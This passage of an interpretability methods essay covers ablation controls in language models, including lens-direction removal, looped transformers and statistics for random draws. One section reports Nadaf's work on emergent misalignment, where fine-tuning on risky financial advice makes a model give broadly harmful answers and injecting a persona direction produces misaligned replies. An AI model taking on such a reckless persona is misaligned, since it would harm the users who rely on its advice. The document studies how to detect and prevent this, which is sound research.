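Gurnee and colleagues set the state's component along the ten most active lens directions to zero at each token position, over a band of layers. The light, medium and heavy versions differ in which layers they cover. All three skip the intact model's ten most probable next tokens, because otherwise a wrong answer might only mean that the removal had deleted the word for the answer. In the spider example, the removal should delete "spider" but leave "8".

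This protection is incomplete. If it applies position by position, a word the model will use several tokens later is unprotected until the model is about to write it. Ten directions may also cover fewer than ten concepts, because "limit", "limits" and "Limit" each have their own direction.

The first test used 50 two-hop questions, which require an unstated intermediate fact, like the spider. The intact model answered nearly all of them correctly. Ablation lowered its accuracy significantly, and the heavy version brought it close to zero. Gurnee and colleagues also measured top-1 agreement on ordinary text, where ablation disturbed most predictions much less than the two-hop answers. Where predictions changed, the text stayed fluent but became more generic. For example, it no longer reflected the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

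The control removed random directions over the medium band. This is a very mild intervention by the k/d rule, because ten random directions in a stream 8,192 wide hold only 0.12 percent of a state's squared length. If the ten most active lens directions held 5 percent, they would hold about 40 times as much. So if removing random directions did no harm, that would show that the number of directions removed does not cause the damage, but the amount of squared length removed still might. The heavy band, where two-hop accuracy fell nearly to zero, would need its own control.

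### Which tasks survive

The fourteen tasks compare the ablated model with intact Sonnet 4.5 and intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. The table groups the tasks by the kind of answer they require.

| What the model must do | Tasks | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an option or judge a text | MMLU exam questions, odd-one-out, sentiment, grammatical acceptability | Almost none, even in the heavy version |
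| Copy an answer from a passage | SQuAD | Almost none, even in the heavy version |
| Produce an answer or a text | Two-hop questions, TriviaQA, analogies, Caesar-cipher decoding, summaries, translation, sonnets | Falls well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Solve maths problems directly | GSM8K without written steps | Much larger than with written steps |
| Solve the same problems step by step | GSM8K with written steps | Much smaller than without them |

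The low two-hop score alone could not distinguish the loss of a particular ability from general damage. Two-hop accuracy would also fall to zero if the model needed the lens directions for all text, as it does the outlier dimensions. The high scores on exam questions and on finding answers in a passage rule this out, because both tasks require the model to process text. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which damage impairs one task and spares another, a dissociation.

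### Do harder tasks simply fail first?

General damage can also produce a dissociation if the impaired tasks are harder. Suppose the damage leaves each step of a task 90 percent reliable. A one-step task then succeeds 90 percent of the time and a six-step task 53 percent, although both depend on the same kind of step. But this simple version cannot explain the two-hop result, because a two-step task would fall to 5 percent only if each step were 22 percent reliable, and one-step tasks would then fall to 22 percent as well.

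But the tasks also differ in how the model has to answer. In all five that survived, it chooses an option, gives a judgement or copies from a passage, and these kinds of answer may tolerate more noise. Suppose the correct answer's score is three standard deviations above each competitor's, and every score has independent noise of one standard deviation. The correct answer then beats three competitors about 96 percent of the time, but 50,000 competitors only about 12 percent. The difference would be smaller with a real vocabulary, because most tokens are implausible in any given context. Even so, the same damage could ruin open-ended answers while having little effect on multiple-choice ones. TriviaQA fits this explanation, since many of its questions need only one fact but the model has to produce the answer itself.

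The maths problems are the best evidence in the battery against both explanations. A step-by-step solution is open-ended and much longer than a direct answer, so general damage has more chances to make it go wrong, but written solutions held up much better than direct answers to the same problems. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model that writes down intermediate results doesn't need to hold them internally. Each written step is also easier to predict than the final answer, so the difficulty of single predictions may still contribute to the result.

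Translation fits their account less well, because the source text is in the prompt. Words the model will soon need may already be active several tokens early, when the exemption does not yet protect them. Removing the same ten directions but exempting every word of the intact model's translation would test this.

### Using the same information in different tasks

A stricter test changes only the task and keeps the information the same. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in one language, such as Spanish, each followed by a question. Within the question, they swapped the lens direction for that language with the one for another, such as French. The model then answered that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected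 an inserted French sentence.

The pattern held across eight passages, and task difficulty explains it poorly. Naming a language is surely easier than writing fluently in it, yet the exchange changed only the naming and the answers to questions that build on it. General damage would also be unlikely to produce exactly the right answers for French. Because this experiment exchanges two directions instead of removing ten, it supports the interpretation of the lens directions more than the interpretation of the battery results.

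Another experiment does use removal, and which of its two tasks fails first depends on the layers where the direction is removed. Each prompt implied a concept without naming it. For example, one mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. The model then had to name either the country described or a different country. Gurnee and colleagues kept the 63 items on which the intact model did both reliably, giving the implied concept a probability of at least 0.85 on the first task and at most 0.15 on the second. They then removed the implied concept's direction from either the early or the late part of the band of layers in which lens directions are active.

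| Layers, as a percentage of depth | Naming the concept | Avoiding the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 38 to 54 | Almost unchanged | Failures increase about fivefold |
| 75 to 92 | Impaired | Failures become even rarer |

A difference in difficulty between the two tasks can't explain both rows. If avoidance failed after early removal only because it is harder, it should also fail first after late removal. Neuropsychologists call this crossed pattern a double dissociation and treat it as much stronger evidence than a single dissociation. The second row partly follows from the method, though, because removing a word's direction late in the model makes that word harder to produce, which hurts naming and helps avoidance.

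The first row therefore matters more, and it has a good control. The items were selected because the model almost never failed on them, so its failure rate had little room to fall, and any disturbance might seem to harm avoidance. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues made a change of equal size along the direction of another concept from the same category, such as a different country. Its effect was significantly smaller. This control is stricter than an isotropic random direction because it matches both the size of the change and the kind of concept.

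### Perturbations of equal size

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how the ablation changes the wording of open-ended replies. They asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness and removed the ten most active lens directions from the layers between 38 and 54 percent of the way through each model. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, made three yes-or-no judgements about whether each reply used experiential language, and the reply's score was the average of the three.

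The ablation sharply lowered the score for experiential language in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The replies were still fluent but described the model's processing in a detached, mechanical way. Control perturbations of the same size left the scores near their usual level. The controls are unlikely to have made the replies unreadable, since unreadable replies would probably have scored low too.

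To make these controls, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how far the lens ablation would move the state at each layer and token position, then moved it the same distance in a different way. For an extended set of controls on Sonnet 4.5, they used two kinds of dictionary, one containing the model's own states on unrelated text and the other containing the directions of sparse-autoencoder features. At each position, they picked the one or ten dictionary directions most closely aligned with the current state and reduced the state's component along them. For example, if the lens ablation would move a state by 20 units and the state has a component of 60 along one dictionary direction, the control reduces that component to 40.

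This design uses norm matching and also a form of usage matching, since the directions it weakens are active at that token. States from unrelated text also contain the common component, so unless the dictionary excludes their average, this control partly tests whether shrinking the common component has the same effect.

A dictionary direction could still overlap with lens directions, and the control would then include part of the intervention under study. Two variants of the control reduce this overlap. One removes each stored state's component along 16 lens directions. The other keeps only the half of the autoencoder features whose directions are least concentrated on a few tokens. Many of these features track syntax or formatting, such as the first digit of a page range.

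The ablation changes wording only within a limited range of strengths. Removing more than ten directions, or extending the ablation to later layers, tended to make replies incoherent. Haiku 4.5 lost coherence before its answers changed in kind, so Gurnee and colleagues could not study the change in wording separately from broken text at any strength. The same ablation can change the content of a large model's replies but only damage those of a smaller one, so researchers have to check coherence in each model.

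When Sonnet 4.5 wrote stories under the same ablation, a judge rated their quality only modestly lower, although they contained less experiential language. Descriptions of other people's experiences changed in the same way, so the ablation affects a general style of writing, not only what the model writes about itself.

Part of the effect may be a direct loss of vocabulary. Before the ablation, "thinking" was among the ten strongest lens tokens at 58 percent of the position and layer combinations examined, and "feeling" at 17 percent. A lens direction is by definition one that promotes its token in later text, so repeatedly removing these two directions should make both words rarer. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raises this concern about other ablations in the study that depend on generated text (in *External commentary on Verbalizable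 Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Norm-matched controls do not address this concern because they do not suppress the same words. Blocking those words at the output, without changing the model's states, would show how much of the effect comes from lost vocabulary.

### Repeating the removal in open models

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, applied a similar ten-direction removal to open-weight models. Qwen3.6-27B is a standard transformer with 64 layers. The others are looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers 16 times. They also tested a version of Ouro with extra training in reasoning.

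For each state, Wang and Reid selected the ten lens directions that together reconstruct it best, converted them into a perpendicular set and removed the subspace they span. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by the directions of ten random tokens. They used only prompts that a model had answered correctly, and counted how often the answer stayed correct. The table also includes their single-direction removals, where the argument is the concept the question is about.

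| Directions removed | Qwen3.6-27B (36 prompts) | Ouro-2.6B (42) | Huginn-0125 (28) | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| The argument | 72% | 71% | 61% | 66% |
| The answer | 53% | 19% | 0% | 26% |
| Ten random tokens | 97% | 88% | 93% | 87% |
| Ten that best reconstruct the state | 64% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Removing ten random-token directions left 87 to 97 percent of the answers intact, so random removal was far from ruining these models. In Qwen, 35 of 36 answers survived the random removal and 23 survived the targeted one. If the one answer lost in the random run was also lost in the targeted run, then 12 answers were lost only in the targeted run and none only in the random run. Otherwise, the counts are 13 and 1. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0005 in the first case and 0.002 in the second, so the effect is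 clearly specific to the chosen directions.

It is less clear that removing intermediate concepts causes this. Wang and Reid do not mention exempting tokens the model is about to produce, so the ten directions may include the answer's. In Huginn, removing the answer's direction alone eliminated every correct answer, so the ten-direction result adds little. In Qwen, removing the answer's direction did more harm than removing all ten, which suggests that the ten often did not include it. The Qwen result is therefore the best evidence here that removing other active concepts does damage.

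The random control is mild here too. It removes the directions for the same ten tokens at every position in a layer, and most of those tokens will have nothing to do with the text. The targeted directions are chosen to account for as much of each state as possible. Even 50 directions chosen this way explain only 4.3 percent of the variance in Qwen, compared with 10.2 percent in Huginn and 21.5 percent in Ouro. The targeted removals were therefore probably much larger in Huginn and Ouro, the looped models, which may be one reason those models lost almost every answer. A control that removes an equal amount of each state would show how much of the difference between the models is due to the size of the removal.

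In the looped models, the effect of a removal also depends on where it happens. When Wang and Reid removed only the argument's direction, and only during Ouro's second loop, all 42 answers survived because later loops rebuilt the missing concept from the prompt. When they removed ten directions in the same loop, only 6 answers survived. In Huginn, removing ten directions near the end of the computation destroyed all 28 answers, while doing so slightly earlier left 27 intact. Huginn feeds the encoded prompt back in at every repetition, and replacing that input partway through changed the final answer within a few repetitions. An early removal can therefore look harmless because the model has time to recompute what is missing.

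Wang and Reid found that random removal usually preserves a short answer. They scored only the next token after each prompt, so their results don't show whether a long reply would stay fluent.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced some of the original results. Swapping two concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. In two-hop questions, swapping the answer's direction always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept's. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which he says may be due to experimental errors or the weaker model.

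Nanda also points out that removing a lens direction deletes only part of a concept, because the lens only approximates the direction the model uses. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.7, removing one leaves 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent, of the component along the other. Pushing the state further in the opposite direction can compensate, but it also adds more of whatever else the lens direction contains. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the concept is unimportant, and a stronger intervention is more likely to break the text.

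This problem arose when Nanda and colleagues studied Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean", whose lens directions become active when Qwen reads ambiguous sentences. Ablating these directions had little effect, but steering against them made the model miss puns and other wordplay more often than steering with the comparison vectors did. For each prompt and vector, they used the strongest steering that still left the replies coherent. This matches the vectors by how much steering the model tolerates instead of by length, which is another way to build a control. But they counted only coherent replies that stayed on topic, so the result may depend on which replies were kept. Nanda also cautions that it is always difficult to rule out that steering is just breaking the model.

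## A persona subspace, and what an adequate random control requires

Nadaf's study of harmful personas is useful for working out what a random control has to match, because the effect is very large and Nadaf states which questions the control leaves unanswered.

Fine-tuning (further training) on bad advice in one narrow area, such as risky financial tips, can make a chat model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf suspected that such training draws on the model's existing representation of what kind of person is writing. He tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and a 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

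To find the directions, Nadaf had the model answer questions under a neutral instruction, then fed each answer back to it twice, once with an instruction that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction that described the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer's words were identical both times, the difference between the model's internal states reflects the description of the writer. Nadaf averaged this difference over each answer's tokens and kept the directions that captured most of the differences, up to four at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf fixed these persona subspaces before any fine-tuning began.

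### Removing the subspace during training

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the persona subspace from every token's state at the three layers. The same projection also removes the subspace component from the gradients that flow backwards through those layers, which training uses to adjust the weights. Nadaf switched the removal off before testing, so the answers show what the model had learned while the subspace was missing.

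For each condition, the table covers 2,100 answers from three training runs. The last column shows the share of financial questions on which the model still behaved like the reckless adviser in its training data.

| Removed during training | Broadly misaligned answers | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of equal rank | 27.5% | 89.4% |

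Broken text does not explain the zero rate, because average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3. Coherence had to be checked because gibberish could also have produced a zero rate under Nadaf's coherence floor. The rate was also zero a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, and the answers were coherent at each point.

The loss of the narrow behaviour is a bigger problem. Before the experiment, Nadaf set a limit of five percentage points for this loss, but the loss was 90. The reckless financial advice may be part of a general recklessness that the subspace carries. But the removal may also have left the model unable to portray any bad character, or unable to learn much from this training data. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still play such a character on request. A harmless fine-tune kept 100 percent of its narrow behaviour under the same removal. This is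 weak evidence because the judge scores both outcomes on the same alignment scale, so anything that raises alignment everywhere will preserve a harmless behaviour and remove a harmful one.

Nadaf also tried ordinary ablation, removing the subspace while an already misaligned model generated its answers. The misalignment rate fell from 27.9 to 17.7 percent, while removing a random subspace left it at 28.2 percent. The subspace thus accounts for only about a third of the trained model's misalignment, at least with this form of removal.

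### Injecting the direction into the original model

To test whether the persona direction is enough to cause misalignment, Nadaf added it to the states of the original model, without any fine-tuning:

h' = h + αsû

Here û is the leading direction of the persona subspace at a layer, s is the median length of the states there, and α sets the strength of the push, so at α = 0.3 the push is 30 percent of the median length. The norm-matched control replaced û with a random direction and kept the push the same length. The table counts an answer as coherent if its score is at least 50.

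| α | Misaligned, persona | Coherent, persona | Misaligned, random | Coherent, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 86.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Up to α = 0.3, the persona direction produces readable but misaligned answers, while the random direction produces no misaligned answers. The misalignment rate is lower at 0.5 because hardly any answers remain coherent enough to count.

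### What the random subspace leaves open

Nadaf has two reservations about the control for the removal. One is that the random subspace had the same rank as the persona subspace but held much less of the state. By the k/d rule, four random directions hold about 0.08 percent (4/5,120) of a state's squared length. In a check before the experiment, at least one persona direction had a typical component of 5 percent or more of the state's length, which is at least 0.25 percent of the squared length. That one direction held at least three times as much as all four random directions together.

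The persona subspace may therefore be special because it concerns personas, or only because the model uses it heavily. Removing any four heavily used directions throughout training might also stop the model from learning the bad advice. A usage-matched control would test this, but Nadaf did not run one.

The other reservation is that Nadaf drew the random subspace only once. The three training runs used different random seeds but removed the same subspace. Their agreement shows that removing this subspace reliably has no effect, but removing a different random subspace might have one.

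Using a new subspace for each run would have required no extra training. Suppose the results vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between subspaces and 2 points between training runs. The average of three runs with the same subspace then has a standard deviation of √(4² + 2²/3), or 4.2 points. With a new subspace for each run, it is √((4² + 2²)/3), or 2.6 points. More training runs with the same subspace reduce only the variation between runs, so even a hundred would leave a standard deviation of about 4 points.

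The reservation about energy matters more than the other one. The calculation for random cuts predicts that removing 0.08 percent of a state will do almost nothing, whichever four random directions are removed. Nineteen more draws would probably also have given rates near 27 percent, and they would not have tested what happens when four directions that the model uses are removed during training.

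### What each control holds fixed

Every control rules out one explanation of an effect and leaves others standing.

| Control | What it holds fixed | Explanation it tests | Explanation that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-matched, isotropic | Number of directions | Removing this many directions has the effect wherever they point | The chosen directions hold more of the state |
| Norm-matched, isotropic | Distance the state moves | Any change of this size has the effect | The model is more sensitive where its states vary |
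| Covariance-matched | The pattern of variation in real states | Any direction along which states typically vary has the effect | The chosen directions are more active than typical ones |
| Usage-matched | Activity on the tokens under study | Removing this much activity has the effect | Any coherent concept has the effect |
| Unrelated concept, with activity matched | Activity, and how the researcher found the direction | Removing any concept has the effect | The direction also carries a related concept |

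A rank-matched control is very easy to pass when the rank is low, because removing a few random directions was unlikely to produce the effect anyway. A norm-matched control is stricter, but in the GPT-2 experiments isotropic directions had mild effects even at equal distance, and covariance-matched directions disturbed predictions more.

Researchers can also create a control direction by shuffling the labels and repeating the procedure that found the real one. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) did this for a direction fitted to a numerical score. Removing the real direction made the score hard to predict from the representations, while removing the control direction changed little.

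How strict this control is depends on how the researcher fits the direction. If the direction is the difference between two group averages, shuffling the labels turns the groups into random samples of states. The difference between their averages then tends to lie along directions in which the states vary most, which makes it a covariance-matched direction. Ordinary least-squares regression instead divides by the variance, so shuffled labels tend to give directions along which the states hardly vary. Removing one of those is an even milder intervention than removing an isotropic direction.

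An unrelated concept is the most demanding of these controls if the researcher also matches its activity. Nadaf built subspaces for writing style and for topic with the same procedure, number of prompts and rank. These were good candidates, but none of the training runs removed them. If removing the style subspace had also brought misalignment to zero, the result would have been weak evidence about personas. A shared version of the persona subspace overlaps with the style subspace by 18 percent, so a researcher would first have to remove the overlap from the control.

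*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses meaningful controls of this kind in models that solve one task in two languages. It removes one of four subspaces from the states at the equals sign: the one that carries the answer in the prompt's language, the matching one for the other language, one from a separately trained model, or a random one of equal rank. The separately trained model's subspace carries answers in that model, but there is little reason to expect two models that started from different random weights to store answers along the same directions. That subspace may be hardly more active in the tested model than a random one, so choosing a subspace that carries answers elsewhere does not guarantee a strict control.

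A researcher who can name an alternative explanation can test it more directly. The persona directions had an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, so removing them might have worked by weakening that character. Nadaf made the persona subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction and repeated the training. Misalignment was still 0.0 percent, which is good evidence against this explanation. This test covers only the named explanation, so a researcher still needs a sample of other active directions to check for explanations nobody has thought of.

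### Matching rank and energy share together

Isotropic directions usually cannot match both the rank and the energy share of a fitted subspace, because the rank k fixes the average share at k/d. Suppose the persona subspace held 5 percent of the squared length. Random subspaces of rank 4 hold 0.08 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, so drawing one that holds 5 percent is practically impossible.

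Fitted directions commonly exceed the random share by a similar margin. In the study with shuffled labels, the fitted direction accounted for between 1.63 and 4.82 percent of the variance in five sets of representations. Random directions accounted for an average of 0.049 to 0.259 percent, depending on the set, and all 500 draws in each set fell below the fitted direction's share.

A random control can match the energy removed, but not the rank, by removing more directions. In a stream 5,120 wide, matching 5 percent of the energy takes 256 random directions. This control tests a different kind of damage, because it removes a little of the state along each of 256 directions instead of a lot along four. For the language subspace that Punglia and colleagues fitted, which held 74 percent of the squared length of the differences between languages, the control would have to remove about 2,650 of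 the 3,584 directions, which would probably destroy the text.

Another option is to keep the rank and enlarge the change. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) removed a direction that separates image states from text states in models that handle both. The removal harmed answers to written questions about spatial arrangement. As a control, it scaled the change along each of 20 random directions until every token's state moved as far as in the real removal. None of the 20 matched the effect of the real removal.

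This rules out distance as the explanation. But a state's component along a random direction is so small that moving the state this far turns the control into an injection, as in the earlier calculation for norm-matched controls.

To keep both the rank and the share, a researcher has to give up isotropic directions. One way is to mix a random direction r with a principal direction p, which is one of the perpendicular directions that account for most of the states' energy:

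u = cos θ · r + sin θ · p

If r is perpendicular to p, the energy share of u is cos²θ times the share of r plus sin²θ times the share of p. Suppose the target is 1.25 percent per direction, p holds 6 percent and r holds 0.02 percent. Then sin²θ = (1.25 − 0.02)/(6 − 0.02) ≈ 0.21, so θ is about 27 degrees. Repeating this with four principal directions that each hold enough energy, while keeping all the directions perpendicular to one another, gives a rank-4 control that holds 5 percent of the energy.

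The first principal direction is often close to the common component, so a control that includes that direction may break the text for that reason alone. The control should therefore exclude it, unless the subspace under study also overlaps with the common component. In that case, the control should overlap with the common component to the same degree.

A simpler method is to draw many covariance-matched directions, measure the share of variance each one holds, and keep those near the target. A covariance-matched direction holds on average about tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ)² of the variance, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. If the states vary equally along 100 directions and not at all along the others, this comes to 1 percent, compared with 0.02 percent for an isotropic direction in a stream 5,120 wide. The researcher has to measure the shares on the same kind of tokens as in the experiment,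 because activity can differ between kinds of text. With self-correction, for example, the features under study became much more active in the passages that mattered.

### How many random draws are enough

Suppose the chosen direction is nothing special and its effect is just one more draw from the distribution that produced the random controls. With N random draws, its effect is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. If m of the random draws have an effect at least as large, the p-value is

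p = (m + 1)/(N + 1)

With N random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), which occurs when the chosen direction has a larger effect than every random one. Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 random directions, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. A researcher who tests ten candidate directions and divides the 0.05 threshold by ten needs at least 199.

The number of draws also limits how rare we can show a similar random effect to be. If a share q of all random directions would match the effect, the chance that none of N draws does is (1 − q)ᴺ. The last column gives the largest q for which this chance is at least 5 percent.

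| Random draws, none matching the effect | Smallest p-value | Share of random directions that could still match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 45% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 15% |
| 60 | 0.016 | 5% |

Many published controls are near the top of this table. Nadaf drew one random subspace, and McKenzie and colleagues drew three random sets of features. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies when models decline to answer, uses a single generation run for its random control, though not for its main experiments. Small p-values in such studies come from comparing many prompts or replies. They show that the chosen direction differs from the particular random directions tested, but not how often another random direction would also differ from them.

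This is largely because each extra draw requires generating and scoring a full set of answers, or in Nadaf's case another training run. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, could compare 12 directions with 192 random ones for each part of a model they examined because they computed the result from the model's weights without generating text. For edits that change the model's answers, they used a single random draw as the control, and they caution that it does not show how much draws vary.

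When compute is limited, adding random directions is often more useful than adding prompts. The study of spatial questions used 60 random directions for one model. This was too slow for another model, so the study used 22 directions and cut the number of questions per task from 250 to 100. With 22 directions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.043. Using five directions with 250 questions per task would have taken about half as much compute, but the p-value could not have fallen below 0.17.

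A small p-value is also weak evidence if the control is weak. If all the random directions are isotropic, a small p-value shows only that the chosen direction doesn't behave like an isotropic one, which its energy share would often have shown already, so twenty usage-matched draws provide better evidence than a thousand isotropic ones.

### When one draw may be enough

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, considers one random draw adequate if the random removal has a small effect in the expected direction, but recommends at least five if the effect is large or surprising. Xu removes attention heads instead of directions, but the statistical problem is the same.

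One experiment uses a small model trained on children's stories, into which Xu mixed passages that give a secret code and later ask for it. Four heads in the first layer find the code. In the harder version of the task, the question comes after a longer gap and more distractions.

| Heads removed from the first layer | Correct codes | Correct codes, harder version | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
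| None | 84.3% | 22.1% | 1.706 |
| The four that find the code | 15.1% | 12.9% | 1.823 |
| Four others, as a control | 84.7% | 34.0% | 1.802 |
| A second random set | 83.1% | 20.4% | 1.754 |

Both random controls lead to the same conclusion on the main task, but on the harder version one raises accuracy by more than half and the other slightly lowers it, so a single draw would have been misleading. Whether one draw is enough depends on the outcome being measured as well as on the intervention.

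Another result seems to need more random draws under Xu's own rule. In a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, removing six selected heads cut accuracy on a copying task from 16.1 to 0.85 percent, while removing random heads from the same layers cut it to 10.6 percent, a drop of about a third. Xu puts the selected heads' effect at about four times the random one, but the published accuracies give a ratio of 2.8, and a different random set might have brought the ratio closer to 1.

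More seriously, the rule requires a researcher to judge from one draw whether random effects are small. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives an example where this would usually fail. The study used Qwen3.5-0.8B, in which 6 of the 24 layers use ordinary attention and the other 18 use a form that needs less compute. Removing the six ordinary attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625. As a control, the researchers removed six randomly chosen layers, in five separate draws.

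The draw that included the model's first layer gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged about 350. A random choice of six of the 24 layers includes the first layer a quarter of the time, so a researcher who made only one draw would miss it three times out of four and conclude that random removal is fairly mild. Even with five draws, there is a 24 percent chance that none includes it.

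The average over all five draws, 41,154 with a standard deviation of 81,609, does not show this pattern. Borobia and colleagues note that the targeted removal looks 66 times less damaging than that average. They rightly urge caution, because without the one extreme draw, random removal did less damage on average than the targeted one. A mean and standard deviation describe such results poorly, so researchers should publish the result of every draw. The first layer is also one of the 18 whose attention takes less compute, so the targeted removal could never have included it. A fairer control would draw only from the remaining layers.

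Low-rank isotropic directions are less likely to produce such surprises, because almost none of them are close to a direction the model depends on. Controls made from real features, coordinates or layers can include something essential by chance. Draws from a stricter control are likely to differ more from one another, so a researcher needs more of them.

### Comparing interventions at equal damage

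Matching the inputs of two interventions, such as their rank or length, does not guarantee that they do equal damage to the text. Researchers can match the damage directly. They vary the strength of both interventions, for instance by removing only a fraction a of the component,

h' = h − a·UUᵀh

or by removing more random directions. At every strength they measure the behaviour, and separately the quality of the text on unrelated prompts. They then plot behaviour against quality for both interventions and compare the two curves at the same quality.

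In an invented example, a chat model with a residual stream 4,096 wide ends 80 percent of its answers to medical questions with a warning, and its text has an average quality of 95 out of 100. Removing a proposed warning direction at every layer lowers the warning rate to 35 percent, while removing one random direction leaves it at 80 percent. This difference of 45 percentage points looks like weaker evidence once the researcher measures quality and varies the strength of both removals.

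| Removal | Text quality | Answers with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 80% |
| Half of the warning component | 90 | 70% |
| Three quarters of it | 82 | 53% |
| All of it | 74 | 35% |
| 1 random direction | 95 | 80% |
| 400 random directions | 91 | 72% |
| 800 random directions | 84 | 57% |
| 1,200 random directions | 73 | 33% |

Removing the whole warning component lowers quality to 74. A straight line between the last two random removals gives a warning rate of 35 percent at that quality, the same as for the warning direction. The random rate is 53 percent at a quality of 82 and 70 percent at 90, so the two curves coincide. Both kinds of removal probably reduce warnings because the warning comes at the end of an answer, and damaged answers often break off before they get there. If the direction controlled warnings, its curve would lie well below the random one, with perhaps 20 percent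 of answers containing a warning at a quality of 90.

Nadaf's injection experiment passes this test. The persona direction made 45.4 percent of answers misaligned while 98.1 percent remained coherent. With the random direction, 100 percent of answers were coherent at α = 0.3 and 86.9 percent at α = 0.5, so coherence must have matched the persona direction's at some strength in between. The random direction's misalignment rate was 0 percent at α = 0.3 and 1.6 percent at α = 0.5. The misalignment gap at equal coherence is therefore probably more than 40 percentage points, although the random results again come from a single direction.

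In Xu's small model, removing the four heads that find the code raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.117, and removing the four control heads raised it by 0.096. The damage to ordinary text was similar, but accuracy on the main task was 15.1 percent without the code-finding heads and 84.7 percent without the control heads.

Comparing directions at equal strength can also hide a real effect. The study of spatial questions built two versions of its direction for the model Liquid, one from synthetic images and one from photographs. Fully removing the synthetic version lowered accuracy on a navigation task from 54.8 to 42.0 percent without harming performance on a logic task. Removing the photographic version at half strength also harmed only navigation, but at three-quarters strength and above it harmed performance on both tasks. A researcher who compared the two versions only at full strength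 would have concluded that the photographic one has no specific effect.

The result depends on how the researcher measures quality. Any single score or average can hide broken text, so matching on several scores and checking their distribution across answers is safer. The random curve also needs repeated draws, because one unusual subspace can shift it.

Matching on text quality doesn't resolve how to interpret Nadaf's removal experiment, because coherence improved when the persona subspace was missing. The relevant damage is to what the model learned, and the conditions are hard to distinguish on that measure. In another set of training runs, Nadaf filtered the weight updates instead of the states. Deleting the updates' component in the persona subspace left broad misalignment at 26.6 percent and the narrow behaviour at 81.9 percent. Keeping only that component gave 11.5 and 50.7 percent.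 Whenever broad misalignment fell substantially, the narrow behaviour also fell.

This may partly reflect the shared alignment scale, so an equal-damage test would need a separate measure of learning, such as how well each model predicts held-out examples of the financial advice. A researcher could weaken the persona removal until the model learned that advice about as well as a model with a usage-matched removal, then compare how often the two give harmful answers to questions on other topics.
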